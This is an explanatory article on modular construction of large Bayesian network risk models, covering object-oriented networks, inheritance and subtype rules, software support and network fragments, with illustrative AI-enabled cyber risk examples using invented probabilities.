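# Object-oriented and modular construction of large Bayesian network risk models

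## What is a Bayesian network, and why are large ones hard to maintain?

A Bayesian network models several uncertain variables and how they depend on one another. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, in which each node stands for one variable, and a probability distribution for each node given the nodes that point to it. Analysts use it to calculate how likely an outcome is and to revise that probability when they learn something new. The underlying probability theory is old, but efficient algorithms for networks of realistic size date only from the 1980s, according to *Building large-scale Bayesian networks* (Neil, Fenton and Nielson, 2000). Early uses included medical diagnosis and the help assistants in Microsoft Office. Risk analysts have since adopted the method for subjects with few records of past accidents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson,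 Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for AI-enabled cyberattacks and cites earlier work on ecological damage, ship collisions and accidents that spread from one industrial unit to the next.

Bayesian networks become harder to maintain as they grow. A network for one kind of attack on one kind of target may fit on a page, but one covering the many ways AI could contribute to harm will not. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed building large networks from submodels that people write and maintain separately, much as programmers build software from modules. Understanding the problems this is meant to solve requires knowing how an ordinary network works.

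### Nodes, arcs and probability tables

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a company will suffer a network breach this year, and uses three yes/no variables as the nodes of a Bayesian network. *Capable model* means criminals have access to an AI model that can write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). *Prompt patching* means the company installs security fixes within days. *Breach* is the outcome. An arrow, called an arc, runs from each of the first two nodes to *Breach*, so they are called its parents and *Breach* is called their child.

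Each node has a probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states under every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents needs only one distribution. In this example, the probability of a capable model is 0.3 and the probability of prompt patching is 0.6. *Breach* needs four rows, one for each combination of its parents' states. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

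| Capable model | Prompt patching | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.30 |
| yes | no | 0.40 |
| no | yes | 0.02 |
| no | no | 0.20 |

These tables fix the probability of every complete state of affairs through one formula, the factorisation of the network:

P(x1, ..., xn) = product over i of P(xi | parents of xi)

The probability that criminals have a capable model, the company patches promptly and a breach still happens is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.30, or 0.054. The probabilities of the four cases that include a breach add up to about 0.17. The analyst can also reason backwards. Cases with a capable model account for 61% of that 0.17, so if a breach has occurred, the probability of a capable model rises from 0.30 to 0.61.

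With three variables, the factorisation barely reduces the number of probabilities needed. Twenty yes/no variables have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a direct description needs a probability for all but one of them. If no node has more than three parents, the network needs at most 160. This reduction comes entirely from the arcs the analyst has left out, and each omission is a claim about the world that may be false.

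### What a missing arc claims

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probability of the other. Three small arrangements of nodes cover all the cases.

In a chain, one variable influences a second, which influences a third. For example, *Capable model* influences *Breach*, which influences *Ransom paid*. Before the analyst knows whether a breach occurred, news of a capable AI model raises the probability of a ransom payment. Once the analyst knows that there was a breach, the same news doesn't change that probability. This holds only if the graph is right. If the AI model also helps the criminals negotiate, the graph needs a direct arc from *Capable model* to *Ransom paid*.

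In a Bayesian network, a common cause is a variable with two or more children. For example, a capable model might raise the probability of a successful intrusion at a bank from 0.05 to 0.5, and do the same at a hospital. The two intrusions are independent once we know whether the model is capable. Until then, a success at the bank makes one at the hospital more likely, because it is evidence that the model is capable. If the probability of a capable model is 0.3, as before, each intrusion has a probability of 0.185, and the probability of both is 0.077. An analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities would get 0.034, less than half the correct figure.

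A common effect instead makes its causes dependent once it is observed. *Capable model* and *Prompt patching* are independent until the analyst learns that a breach has happened. The breach raised the probability of a capable model to 0.61. If the analyst then learns that the company had neglected its patches, the probability falls to 0.46, because the neglect partly explains the breach. Evidence about a descendant of the common effect, such as a ransom payment, also makes the two causes dependent.

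D-separation extends these cases to graphs of any size. *Evaluating Flight Crew Performance by a Bayesian Network Model* defines two variables as d-separated if every path between them contains an intermediate node that either is the middle of a chain or a common cause and has a known state, or is a common effect with no evidence about it or any of its descendants. D-separated variables are conditionally independent given the evidence, whatever numbers the tables contain. Much of the later case for submodels relies on d-separation, because modellers can use it to identify which nodes shield one part of a graph from another.

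### How software computes the updated probabilities

Summing over every combination of states, as in the breach example, is impractical for a large network. Software usually builds a junction tree instead, gathering the variables into overlapping groups, called cliques, and arranging the groups in a tree. With *Ransom paid* added, the breach example has one group containing *Breach* and its two parents, and another containing *Breach* and *Ransom paid*. Evidence about the ransom changes the second group's table, and the software passes a summary of that table, in terms of the shared variable *Breach*, to the first group. In a larger tree, such messages run inwards to one chosen group and back out again, after which every group has correct probabilities for its own variables. The amount of computation depends far more on the size of the groups than on their number, because a group of 10 yes/no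 variables has 1,024 combinations of states, a group of 20 has over a million and a group of 30 has over a billion. Computation therefore grows exponentially with the size of the largest clique, as Koller and Pfeffer (1997) note in *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks*. Finding the best possible junction tree is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

### Two barriers, and a third problem

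Many builders of networks had more trouble with construction than with computation. Neil, Fenton and Nielson, who had built networks for clients since 1993 on subjects from vehicle reliability to software quality, found running a finished network "relatively painless". The two barriers they name to building one are choosing a graph that makes sense and obtaining the numbers for the tables from experts.

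Textbooks are little help with building the graph, because their examples are so small that the direction of every arc is obvious. Neil and colleagues describe someone who puts a hand out of the window to judge the temperature. The arc can run from the temperature to the cold hand, following causation, or from the hand to the temperature, following inference, and either is mathematically valid. Mixing the two conventions in a large network makes it unclear what the arrows mean. Neil and colleagues found that their experts also struggled to decide how finely to divide a subject into nodes and what to do about two competing models of the same thing. The experts also didn't readily think in terms of conditional dependence, which is what the graph expresses.

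A Bayesian network's graph can commit its builders to thousands of independence assumptions. *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* describes a model whose structure, supplied by experts, implied over 8,000 independence relationships. The modellers kept only relationships between single variables, selected those that looked counter-intuitive, and asked a new group of experts about 34 of them. This was a sensible use of the experts' time, but it left nearly all of the 8,000 relationships without a direct check.

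The second barrier is the size of the probability tables. Each additional yes/no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's table. A yes/no node with 10 yes/no parents has 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, combinations of parent states and needs one probability for each (the probability of "no" follows from that of "yes"). An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 17 hours for that node. Tables also grow with the number of states per node, so a four-state node with three four-state parents has a table of 256 entries.

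Actual projects reach the limit much sooner. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, describe a model of bee populations in the United Kingdom for which ten experts supplied 32 values, each with a best estimate and an interval, over two rounds. The modellers had wanted more than two states for each parent node but used only two so that the experts could finish in time. With three parents of three states each, the bee table would have had 27 rows instead of 8.

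Both barriers can sometimes be overcome. Neil and colleagues describe a very positive experience of obtaining probabilities for Hailfinder, a large weather-forecasting network. Modellers can also use shortcuts such as noisy-OR, which derives a whole probability table from roughly one number per parent, and divorcing, which inserts an intermediate node to split a large table into smaller ones. Both shortcuts rest on assumptions about how causes combine, and someone has to judge whether those assumptions hold.

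Koller and Pfeffer describe another difficulty, which appears only after the first version of a model is finished. In an ordinary Bayesian network, the only way to reuse a piece of a model is to copy it by hand. If the original later changes, the modeller must correct every model that contains a copy. They compare this to programming with logic circuits and, borrowing from programming languages, propose reusable classes that connect to the rest of a model through defined interfaces. For example, somebody might have pasted a phishing step, in which fraudulent messages trick employees into giving up their passwords, into six attack scenarios. If a new field study changes the estimated success rate, the modeller has to find all six copies and work out which of them a colleague has since altered on purpose.

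### Why many risk pathways make this worse

A risk pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a hazard, such as a dangerous AI capability, to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI estimate how often somebody starts each sequence, how likely it is to run to completion and how much damage follows. Sorting cyberattacks by type of attacker, target and method gives them 560 possible combinations, from which they select a small set based on historical data and plausibility.

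Even a small set of risk models strains the supply of experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the companion report on cyberattacks, presents nine risk models. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, but only for one of the models. To produce estimates at scale, the team experimented with language models in the role of experts, citing the common criticism that quantitative risk assessment scales poorly.

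According to the SaferAI methodology, narrow steps are easier to estimate individually and to match to a test of AI capability. But they multiply the effort required, which "can rapidly become prohibitive", and experts may picture different mechanisms behind the same narrow step. One of the methodology's rules of thumb is to avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. This keeps each model simple enough to quantify but leaves out some of the branching in real attacks.

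Interactions between pathways are the harder part. Nine pathways of ten variables each contain 405 pairs of variables that an arc might join within pathways, and 3,600 between them. Most of these pairs will have no arc, but someone has to know enough to rule them out, and people who know ransomware seldom know power grids. Some of the connections will certainly be real. For example, the same AI model may help with several kinds of attack, and the same safeguard may hinder them all. Leaving out a shared cause like this produces the error in the bank and hospital example, where the calculated probability of both disasters was less than half the true value. Including it adds a parent to a table in every pathway it affects, which doubles the size of each of those tables if the cause has two states. It may also join variables from different pathways into one large clique, which would make computation,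 so far the easy part, a constraint as well.

Jackson and colleagues leave open whether AI risk thresholds need one extensive network or several, perhaps one for each class of threshold. In the near term, they expect small and medium-sized networks that address narrow questions. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it postpones the question of shared causes. If separate networks include the same AI model as a variable, each will contain its own copy of people's beliefs about that model.

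Maintaining a Bayesian network involves two kinds of change. The first is new evidence about a variable already in the network. The user enters the evidence and the algorithm updates the other probabilities, which is why *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for a field in which evaluations of new models keep arriving. The second is a change in what people believe about the structure itself, such as a new route of attack or a step that AI agents now carry out without human help. Algorithms of this kind do not redraw the graph. Jackson and colleagues call the long-term maintenance of a network "non-trivial" and stress that its structure needs regular review along with its numbers.

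A method for building large networks must therefore limit the effort of building, checking and revising them. A team must be able to build the model, including its tables, in the hours its experts can spare. People who did not build it must be able to check that the arcs and numbers express what the experts believe, without reviewing thousands of independence claims one by one. When the evidence or the team changes, someone must be able to revise one part and know which other parts to recheck.

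## How does an object-oriented Bayesian network define reusable submodels?

Koller and Pfeffer's object-oriented Bayesian network lets a modeller define a phishing step once and refer to that definition in six attack scenarios, instead of pasting a copy into each. The definition is a class, and each use of it in a larger model is an instance. The framework is a small formal language for writing classes and connecting instances, and it gives the connected model a precise meaning in probability theory.

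### A safeguard written once

Suppose a company has a team that monitors its network for intruders. A class called *Safeguard* describes the team with four yes/no nodes. *Capable model* means, as before, that criminals have an AI model that can write working exploits. *Fully staffed* means the team has all the people it needs. *Detected* means the team notices an attack in time, and its parents are *Capable model* and *Fully staffed*. *Blocked* means the attack fails, and its only parent is *Detected*.

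The class needs six probabilities, all invented here. Two are for *Blocked*, which has probability 0.8 if the team detects the attack and 0.1 if it doesn't, since some attacks fail by luck. The other four are for *Detected* and appear in the third column below. The last column is calculated from all six.

| Capable model | Fully staffed | Probability of *Detected* | Resulting probability of *Blocked* |
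|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| no | yes | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| no | no | 0.60 | 0.52 |

*Capable model* and *Fully staffed* are the inputs of the class. The class has no probability tables for them, because their probabilities come from the model that uses it. *Blocked* is the output, and *Detected* is an encapsulated node. Inputs and outputs form the interface. Nodes outside the class may feed the inputs or have *Blocked* as a parent, but no arc may connect them directly to *Detected*.

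An analyst modeling ten such teams would have 60 probabilities to maintain after copying the submodel ten times, but only 6 with ten instances of the class. If a field study finds that fully staffed teams detect 40% of attacks by criminals with a capable model, rather than the 50% in the model, the analyst changes one number instead of ten.

This saves writing and upkeep, but it doesn't make the network smaller. Each of the ten teams still needs its own *Detected* and *Blocked* nodes, which makes 20 nodes whether the analyst used copies or instances. Software can reuse some calculations across instances, but it can't treat the ten teams as one. Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024) note in *A comparison of graphical methods*, a study of ways to chart the evidence in a murder trial, that computation in an object-oriented network "still takes place at the level of the basic nodes".

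All instances of a class have identical tables. Langseth and Nielsen (2003) call this the OO assumption in *Fusion of Domain Knowledge with Data for Structural Learning*. The assumption may well be false, since ten teams seldom perform equally well. An analyst who knows that one team is weaker can add an input that accounts for the difference or write a variant of the class for that team.

Two teams can share a table but have different outcomes, since one may detect an attack that the other misses. If they face the same criminals, as in the bank and hospital example, *Capable model* is a common cause of their results. The analyst has to represent this by connecting both *Capable model* inputs to the same outside node, because the class does not do so by itself. With this connection, if both teams are fully staffed and the probability of a capable model is 0.3, each safeguard fails with probability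 0.354, and both fail with probability 0.142.

### Objects as functions

Koller and Pfeffer build their language from objects, which have attributes. A simple object, such as *Detected*, has some inputs and one output, and corresponds to an ordinary node with its probability table. A complex object, such as a safeguard, has inputs, outputs and encapsulated attributes. Each output or encapsulated attribute is itself an object, simple or complex, so one submodel can contain another. The inputs only receive values from outside, like the parameters of a function in a computer program, and are not objects themselves.

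Every object in the language has a stochastic function, and the comparison with ordinary functions is central to the design. Given a set of inputs, a stochastic function returns a probability distribution over the possible values instead of a single value. For a capable model and a fully staffed team, the safeguard's function gives a probability of 0.40 that the team detects the attack and it fails, 0.10 that the team detects it but it succeeds, 0.05 that it goes undetected but fails, and 0.45 that it goes undetected and succeeds. The total probability that the attack fails is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, which is the value in the first row of the table.

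An analyst who has no interest in detection could keep only the last column. Koller and Pfeffer call this iconizing an object. It removes the encapsulated nodes but preserves the probabilistic relation between inputs and outputs. They suggest starting with iconized objects and opening up the ones that turn out to matter. The iconized safeguard has four probabilities instead of six. But with the fuller version, one expert can judge how often teams notice attacks, another can judge what happens afterwards, and the analyst can enter evidence about detection.

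Koller and Pfeffer use a car as their example. Its one input is the owner, a structured variable that combines age, gender, income and a physical description. The car contains simple objects, such as mileage, and complex ones, such as the engine and the brakes. Its outputs are its current value, top speed, braking power and steering safety. An engine has many details, but the rest of the car can use only its reliability and power. Each connection specifies which attribute supplies which input, and the two must have the same type, meaning the same set of possible values. For example, the top-speed node's input for engine power cannot receive engine reliability by mistake.

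Encapsulation limits where arcs may go, but users can still observe and query the encapsulated nodes. In Koller and Pfeffer's model of a road accident, the road's location is encapsulated, but a user can still ask for the probability of no damage given that the driver is under 20 and the location is rural. In the safeguard example, an investigator who learns that a team missed an attack can enter that fact at *Detected*, although no outside node has an arc to it.

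### Why the parts define a single distribution

A complete model consists of a set of class definitions and one outermost object, called the Situation, which has no inputs. In the accident model, the Situation contains a driver, a car, the weather and a road, along with four simple objects. By Koller and Pfeffer's theorem 2.15, such a model specifies exactly one probability distribution over everything in the Situation, including the encapsulated attributes.

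The proof works upwards from the smallest parts. A simple object's table gives a distribution for every combination of its inputs, so it defines a stochastic function. In a complex object, the absence of cycles means that the parts can be put in an order in which each comes after the parts that feed it. Fixing the object's inputs and the values of the earlier parts then fixes the inputs of the next part, whose own function supplies its distribution. The probability of a full set of values is a product:

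P(v1, ..., vn | inputs of the object) = product over i of P(vi | inputs of part i)

This is the factorisation of an ordinary Bayesian network, with whole submodels in place of single nodes. The same argument applies at each level until it reaches the Situation. It always does, because no class may contain an instance of itself, even indirectly, so the nesting is finite.

The product is valid only if each part depends on the earlier parts solely through its inputs. An analyst who writes a class therefore makes an independence claim about everything left out of its interface. If two monitoring teams buy the same faulty detection tool and *Safeguard* has no input for the tool, the model treats their detection failures as independent once the two listed inputs are known. The theorem guarantees that the model has one definite meaning, but not that it describes the world correctly.

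A definite meaning is still useful. A programmer could join pieces of a network with ordinary code, but readers would then have to understand the code to know what the finished model means. Koller and Pfeffer stress that readers don't need this knowledge to understand their models.

Flattening turns an object-oriented network into one ordinary Bayesian network. It has a node for every simple object, and an arc wherever one simple object's output supplies another's input. Each node keeps the probability table from its class. Koller and Pfeffer show in theorem 3.3 that the result is a proper Bayesian network, without cycles, and that it defines the same distribution as the original. Any standard inference algorithm can therefore be used on it.

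Langseth and Nielsen reorganise an existing 27-node network, which classifies car insurance applications by expected claim cost, into six classes, including *Car*, *Driver* and *Theft*. Flattening these classes returns the original network. *Car* has two inputs, the vehicle's year and make, and five outputs, such as mileage and value. The airbag node stays encapsulated because only other nodes in *Car* use it. Each class occurs once, so this version doesn't reduce the number of probability tables, but it lets a reader study the car without reading the rest of the network.

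### Inheritance and the subtype rule

Inheritance lets the analyst create a subclass by naming an existing class and listing only the changes. For example, a monitoring team that uses an AI tool to rank alerts by urgency could be modelled as a subclass of *Safeguard*, which avoids copying the parts that stay the same. In Koller and Pfeffer's example, a sports car is a subclass of car with a fuel-injected engine, a different table for its original value and a new output for acceleration. The subclass inherits everything else, including later corrections to the shared parts. Koller and Pfeffer allow each subclass only one parent class, to avoid the complications of multiple inheritance.

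Someone who replaces a *Safeguard* with an instance of the subclass needs to know that the connections will still fit. Koller and Pfeffer's subtype rule sets the conditions:

- The replacement must have every output of the original, because nodes elsewhere may depend on it. It may also have new outputs.
- The replacement may not have an input that the original lacked, because the existing model has nothing to supply it. It may have fewer inputs.

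The types must also be compatible. A new version of an output must be usable wherever the old one was, and a new version of an input must accept every value that the old one accepted. Koller and Pfeffer allow a subclass to divide a variable more finely if each new state belongs to one of the old ones. For example, they divide the top band of a four-band income variable into three, giving six bands. A risk analyst might want to divide "harm" into "moderate harm" and "severe harm" in a more detailed submodel.

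Koller and Pfeffer then show that the rule on inputs is too strict. They take a class for roads and add a subclass for commuter roads, with a new output, *Traffic*. Traffic depends on the road's location, which is already in the class, and on the time of day, which the subclass would need as a new input. The rule forbids this. Yet substituting a commuter road for an ordinary road would do no harm, because a model written for ordinary roads cannot contain anything that depends on *Traffic*.

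Their solution is to check only the part of the interface that the old model could have used. The projected interface type of a subclass consists of the old outputs and the inputs on which those outputs depend, directly or through other nodes. For the commuter road, this excludes *Traffic* and the time of day. The remaining interface satisfies the subtype rule, so the commuter road counts as a proper subclass. If the modeller also made one of the road's old outputs depend on traffic, the projected interface would include the time of day and the subclass would fail the check.

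For the alert-ranking safeguard, the analyst can therefore add an output for the team's workload, with a new input for the number of alerts. But if the tool's quality affects *Blocked*, a new input for tool quality is not allowed, and the analyst must either put that variable inside the subclass or revise *Safeguard* itself. This is awkward because analysts often write a variant of a risk submodel when a new factor affects the old outcome.

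The rule also doesn't check probabilities, only connections. A subclass that reversed every probability in *Safeguard* would pass, so modelers still need to recheck the results that depend on a substitution, even when the rule allows it.

### What the language cannot express

A model written in this language has a fixed structure. Koller and Pfeffer give the example of the accident model, where cars carry different numbers of passengers and each number needs a different model. Similarly, a model with ten safeguards can represent uncertainty about whether each one works, but not about whether there are ten or eleven. The language also cannot state a condition on a group of objects, such as that at least one of three passengers is a child. Some later methods, including assembly from network fragments, allow the number of objects to vary from case to case.

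The language also cannot express uncertainty about which objects are related. Suppose a criminal group uses one of two AI models, and nobody knows which. An analyst can work around this by adding a node for the group's choice and drawing arcs from both models. This is easy with two candidates, but each additional candidate enlarges the probability table of the node where the arcs meet.

Finally, the objects are static, which is a serious restriction for modelling a contest between attackers and defenders. An analyst might want one object each for the attacker and the defender, with attributes for January, February and March. The attacker's move in January influences the defender's response in February, which influences the attacker's move in March. An ordinary Bayesian network can represent this without a cycle because no variable influences itself. However, the two objects depend on each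 other, and the language does not allow cycles between objects. The analyst could group the full state of both sides into one object per month, but Koller and Pfeffer call this inelegant and inefficient because it breaks the encapsulation of each side.

### Bangsø and Wuillemin's version

In 2000, Olav Bangsø and Pierre-Henri Wuillemin proposed a version that is closer to how modellers draw networks. A class is a graph with input nodes, output nodes and encapsulated nodes, some of which may be instances of other classes. In the doctoral thesis *Inférence probabiliste structurée dans les modèles graphiques probabilistes orientés-objet*, which Wuillemin co-supervised, Torti writes that the two versions have equivalent expressive power, except that the newer one can also represent change over time. Torti finds the older definitions confusing, especially about the difference between a class,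 an object and an instance.

In the newer version, an input node is a placeholder for a node elsewhere. A reference link joins the two to show that they are the same variable, unlike an arc, which shows that one variable influences another. Flattening merges the linked nodes into one. An output of a nested instance is visible only to the class that directly contains that instance. If anything further out needs the output, the containing class must pass it on through an output of its own. This keeps a class from depending on details nested several levels down in another.

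The main practical difference is that an input can have a default distribution, which applies when the modeler leaves the input unconnected. Langseth and Nielsen illustrate this with a farm. A general cow class has the cow's mother and food as inputs, and milk and meat production as outputs. A subclass for milk cows adds music as an input, and a subclass for meat cows adds the weather. The model specifies the mothers of only two of the farm's four cows, so the other two use the default distribution for the mother.

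Defaults for inputs solve the problem with the alert-ranking safeguard. A subclass can add an input that affects an existing output, because a model that doesn't supply the input will use the default. In this version, a subclass only has to contain all the nodes of its parent class. Each node inherits its probability table unless it has different parents in the network or the modeller overwrites the table.

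But defaults can also hide a missing connection. Suppose an analyst forgets to connect the *Capable model* inputs of the two fully staffed safeguards, and the default probability is 0.3. Each safeguard still fails with the correct probability, 0.354, so the analyst won't find the error by checking them one at a time. However, the flattened network now contains two unrelated *Capable model* nodes, and the probability that both safeguards fail drops from 0.142 to 0.125, the product of their individual failure probabilities. Under Koller and Pfeffer's rules, the model would be incomplete until someone supplied the inputs. For risk models with shared causes, listing all inputs that use their defaults would be a sensible check.

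Bangsø and Wuillemin represent time with a class for one period, whose inputs can refer to nodes in the previous period. Langseth and Nielsen explain that such a class can contain instances of other classes. In the model of attackers and defenders, each month's class could therefore contain a new attacker instance and a new defender instance, both receiving information from the previous month. This avoids the cycle but spreads each side's history over several instances.

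Torti's remaining criticism is that neither version lets a subclass specialise the states it inherits. For example, a general class for equipment might have the states "functional" and "dysfunctional", while a subclass for printers needs to distinguish a paper jam from a lack of ink. The criticism seems too harsh on Koller and Pfeffer, whose income bands do specialise states in this way, although they only sketch how the finer states would map onto the old ones.

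### What software supports

Software supports only part of what the theory describes. Samiullah, Albrecht and Nicholson (2017), in *The iOOBN framework*, identify the 2003 version of HUGIN, a widely used commercial program, as the first implementation of object-oriented Bayesian networks. The manual for HUGIN's programming interface has a chapter on building these networks, including ones that contain decisions. HUGIN users can define classes, place instances inside other classes and flatten the result. As of 2017, however, HUGIN had no inheritance, so users had to maintain each variant of a class by hand as a separate class. Most other Bayesian network packages did not support classes.

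Samiullah and colleagues built a prototype on top of HUGIN that adds inheritance. It also has abstract classes, which lack some of their probabilities, and interfaces, which consist of input and output nodes without probability tables. A team can put an interface into a larger model as a placeholder while someone else works on the submodel. The model cannot run until complete classes have replaced all the placeholders.

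Research software supports inheritance more fully. Torti's thesis describes SKOOL, a modelling language with classes, interfaces, instances and inheritance, developed alongside the aGrUM software library. Torti's framework also permits multiple inheritance and the finer states that printers require. The O3PRM language belongs to the same line of work, and its *Bibliography* cites Koller and Pfeffer, Bangsø and Wuillemin, and Torti. The documentation of pyAgrum, the Python version of aGrUM, covers object-oriented probabilistic relational models.

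These relational models instead connect classes through reference slots, which are named links that let one class read another's nodes. In Torti's example, whether a computer has power depends on its room's power supply, which the computer class reaches through the room class. Samiullah and colleagues object that this breaks encapsulation, because anyone who changes the room class must consider what other classes read through it. They add that the relational approach lacks HUGIN's decision nodes and that they found few real applications of it. They were presenting a competing tool, but their first objection matters for risk models, where an interface is meant to let one team revise a submodel without studying all the others.

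Object-oriented networks of any kind are still a small proportion of Bayesian networks. Samiullah and colleagues suggest that this is partly because software is limited and modellers have no established guidelines for designing classes. They also acknowledge that defining classes may not be worth the extra work for a small model or one that will be used only once.

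## How do network fragments assemble a model for a particular case?

Classes suit a model whose parts the analyst can list in advance. *Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 1997) describes a case where the analyst can't do this. A military intelligence analyst has to work out from scattered reports which enemy units are in an area and what they are doing. A radar signal typical of an SA6, a type of anti-aircraft missile battery, may come from an unidentified unit in an earlier photograph, from a battery that gave off a similar signal hours ago and has since moved, or from a battery that nobody has noticed before. The number of units in the model depends on which of these is the source.

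The relevant variables also change from case to case. A radar's mode of operation helps show what a missile battery is doing, but that variable doesn't apply to a unit without a radar. One fixed network works for medical diagnosis, where only the findings differ from patient to patient. For military situations, Laskey and Mahoney propose a library of network fragments, which are small sets of related variables and the probabilistic relations among them. Software assembles a new network from the library for each case.

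### What a fragment contains

Earlier systems of this kind mostly stored one rule per variable. Laskey and Mahoney chose a larger unit because experts tend to think about related variables together. (Idioms, which are patterns of reasoning without probabilities, serve a similar purpose.)

A fragment contains resident variables and usually some input variables. A resident variable has its probability distribution in the fragment. An input variable influences the resident variables, but its own distribution is stored elsewhere. Written as a fragment, the monitoring team's *Safeguard* would have *Detected* and *Blocked* as resident variables and *Capable model* and *Fully staffed* as inputs. Unlike a class, a fragment has no list of outputs and does not encapsulate variables such as *Detected*, so any other fragment may use them as inputs.

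Variables also have identifying attributes, which are blanks for the particular thing and time they describe. The activity of an SA6 battery has one for the unit and one for the time. Filling them in with "unit B654" and "period 1" creates an instance. The fragment passes the same unit to all its variables, so the software can't accidentally combine one battery's activity with another's location. The same fragment can be reused for any number of batteries and time periods.

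A hypothesis-conditioned fragment holds only under a particular hypothesis, such as that the unit is an SA6 battery. When a unit's type is uncertain, the software retrieves a fragment for each possible type and combines them into a multi-fragment. Every resident variable must then have a distribution under every hypothesis, so the radar's mode has a special state, "NA", for units without a radar. This arrangement lets an expert on missile batteries describe them without mentioning tanks.

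Conditioning can also reduce the number of probabilities experts must supply. In *Representing and Combining Partially Specified CPTs* (Mahoney and Laskey, 1999), a unit that wants to avoid dangerous roads and aerial photographers decides whether to move or hide based on the wind, the rain and the time of day. These three variables have two states each, which gives eight combinations, but experts need to supply only four distributions. For example, dry daylight exposes the unit to photographers whether or not there is wind, so the windy and calm cases share a distribution.

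### Merging several accounts of one variable

Two fragments may contain different causes of the same variable. Influence combination is the rule that merges their information into one probability table. The rule is defined for the variable, and the order in which the software combines the fragments does not affect the result. In the simplest version, one fragment contains all the parents and supplies the whole table. Any ordinary Bayesian network can be split into fragments in this way, one for each node.

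Noisy-OR is the best-known rule for merging partial accounts. Suppose one fragment describes how phishing leads to a breach and another describes how a software exploit does. Phishing has a strength of 0.3, meaning that it would cause a breach with probability 0.3 if nothing else could. The exploit has a strength of 0.5. A background probability of 0.1 covers all the causes outside the model. A breach fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so:

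P(breach) = 1 − (1 − background) × product over the causes present of (1 − strength)

With both causes present, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.685. The probability is 0.55 with the exploit alone, 0.37 with phishing alone and 0.1 with neither. Ten causes require 11 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a full table. An analyst can also leave whole groups of causes out of a particular case. Laskey and Mahoney's example is a medical network with hundreds of possible diseases, where information about the patient may rule out entire categories.

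Noisy-OR requires yes/no variables and assumes that causes act independently, so that each one's chance of producing the effect doesn't depend on whether the others succeed. This assumption fails if one safeguard blocks several attacks. Suppose the company's monitoring works on half of all days and stops both kinds of attack on those days. On the other days, phishing succeeds with probability 0.6 and the exploit always succeeds. Averaged over all days, the strengths are still 0.3 and 0.5. But phishing now succeeds only on days when the exploit would have succeeded anyway, so it doesn't raise the probability of a breach. If monitoring doesn't affect the background causes, the true probability of a breach is 0.55, compared with the 0.685 that noisy-OR gives.

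The remedy is to make monitoring a parent of *Breach* and use a separate noisy-OR for each monitoring state. Similarly, Laskey and Mahoney model how good a location is for a missile battery by combining two influences with noisy-MIN, a related rule, separately for each activity the battery might be engaged in.

Noisy-OR can also underestimate a probability. If criminals need both a stolen password and an exploit, each cause has almost no strength by itself. The calculated probability of a breach then stays close to 0.1 even when both are present and a breach is nearly certain.

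### Can two authors define the same variable?

Neil, Fenton and Nielson object that if two fragments may define the same variable, neither author can work without knowing about the other. Suppose one team writes the phishing fragment and another writes a fragment for stolen passwords, each with strength 0.3. Most of the passwords in the second team's data were stolen through phishing, but noisy-OR treats the two as separate causes and raises the probability of a breach from 0.685 to 0.78, even though the actual risk hasn't changed. A reviewer who reads only one of the fragments may find it reasonable.

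This objection seems right. Influence combination specifies the arithmetic, but somebody still has to check that the causes are distinct and that the rule suits them. One person could own *Breach*, choose its rule and keep a list of its causes. Fragment authors would then need to consult that owner instead of one another, but they could no longer work entirely alone.

Later versions of the approach became stricter. Laskey, Mahoney and Wright (2001), in *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction*, leave out influence combination to simplify their presentation and allow each type of variable to be resident in only one fragment. Laskey (2006), in *MEBN*, also requires a single home fragment for each variable, but suggests in a footnote that this could be relaxed to let separate fragments hold separate groups of causes. That change would bring back the problem that Neil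 and colleagues describe.

### From a query to a finished network

The software needs a query before it can assemble anything. In *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 1998), a query names target variables, whose probabilities the user wants, and evidence variables, whose states the user has observed. It also gives the context, such as the type of unit, which determines which fragments apply. The basic procedure works backwards from effects to causes:

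1. Put the target and evidence variables on a list.
2. Take a variable from the list and find a fragment that fits the context and has this variable as a resident. Fill in its identifying attributes.
3. Add the variable to the network with its probability table, and put its parents on the list. If the variable is already in the network, only add the missing arc.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

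The result contains the target and evidence variables and all their ancestors. The software can drop any ancestors that the evidence d-separates from the targets. It can also remove nuisance nodes, which affect the answer but lie on no path by which the evidence could influence a target. Since the evidence doesn't change their contribution, the software can calculate it in advance and include it in the tables of the remaining nodes. The minimal network that remains is called a situation-specific network.

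Mahoney and Laskey give the example of an artillery battalion that is reportedly moving in heavy rain. An intercepted message suggests that one of its batteries is stationary. The user asks whether the battalion will still be moving later and how suitable two locations are for the battery. The library has one fragment for a location's suitability, and the software uses it twice, once for each location. It also removes the variables for the units' missions and the types of unit they support. The *Activity* variable has six parents in its full form, but a shorter version of its table needs only three.

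To save time, the software can store some results, such as the graph of a variable's ancestors or a table that already includes the nuisance nodes. But a change to one fragment may make the results stored for others outdated, and Mahoney and Laskey concede that keeping them current is relatively demanding in a library that is updated regularly. They expected graphs to change little once experts had supplied them, but that may not hold for AI risk, where new routes of attack change the graph. The basic procedure doesn't need the stored results, so a team with a fast-changing library could do without them.

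A library must meet four conditions to guarantee an answer to every query:

- Every variable outside the context must be resident in at least one fragment for each context.
- If several fragments share a resident variable, they must satisfy the requirements of its combination rule.
- The graph must have no cycles.
- A child must have all the identifying attributes of its parents.

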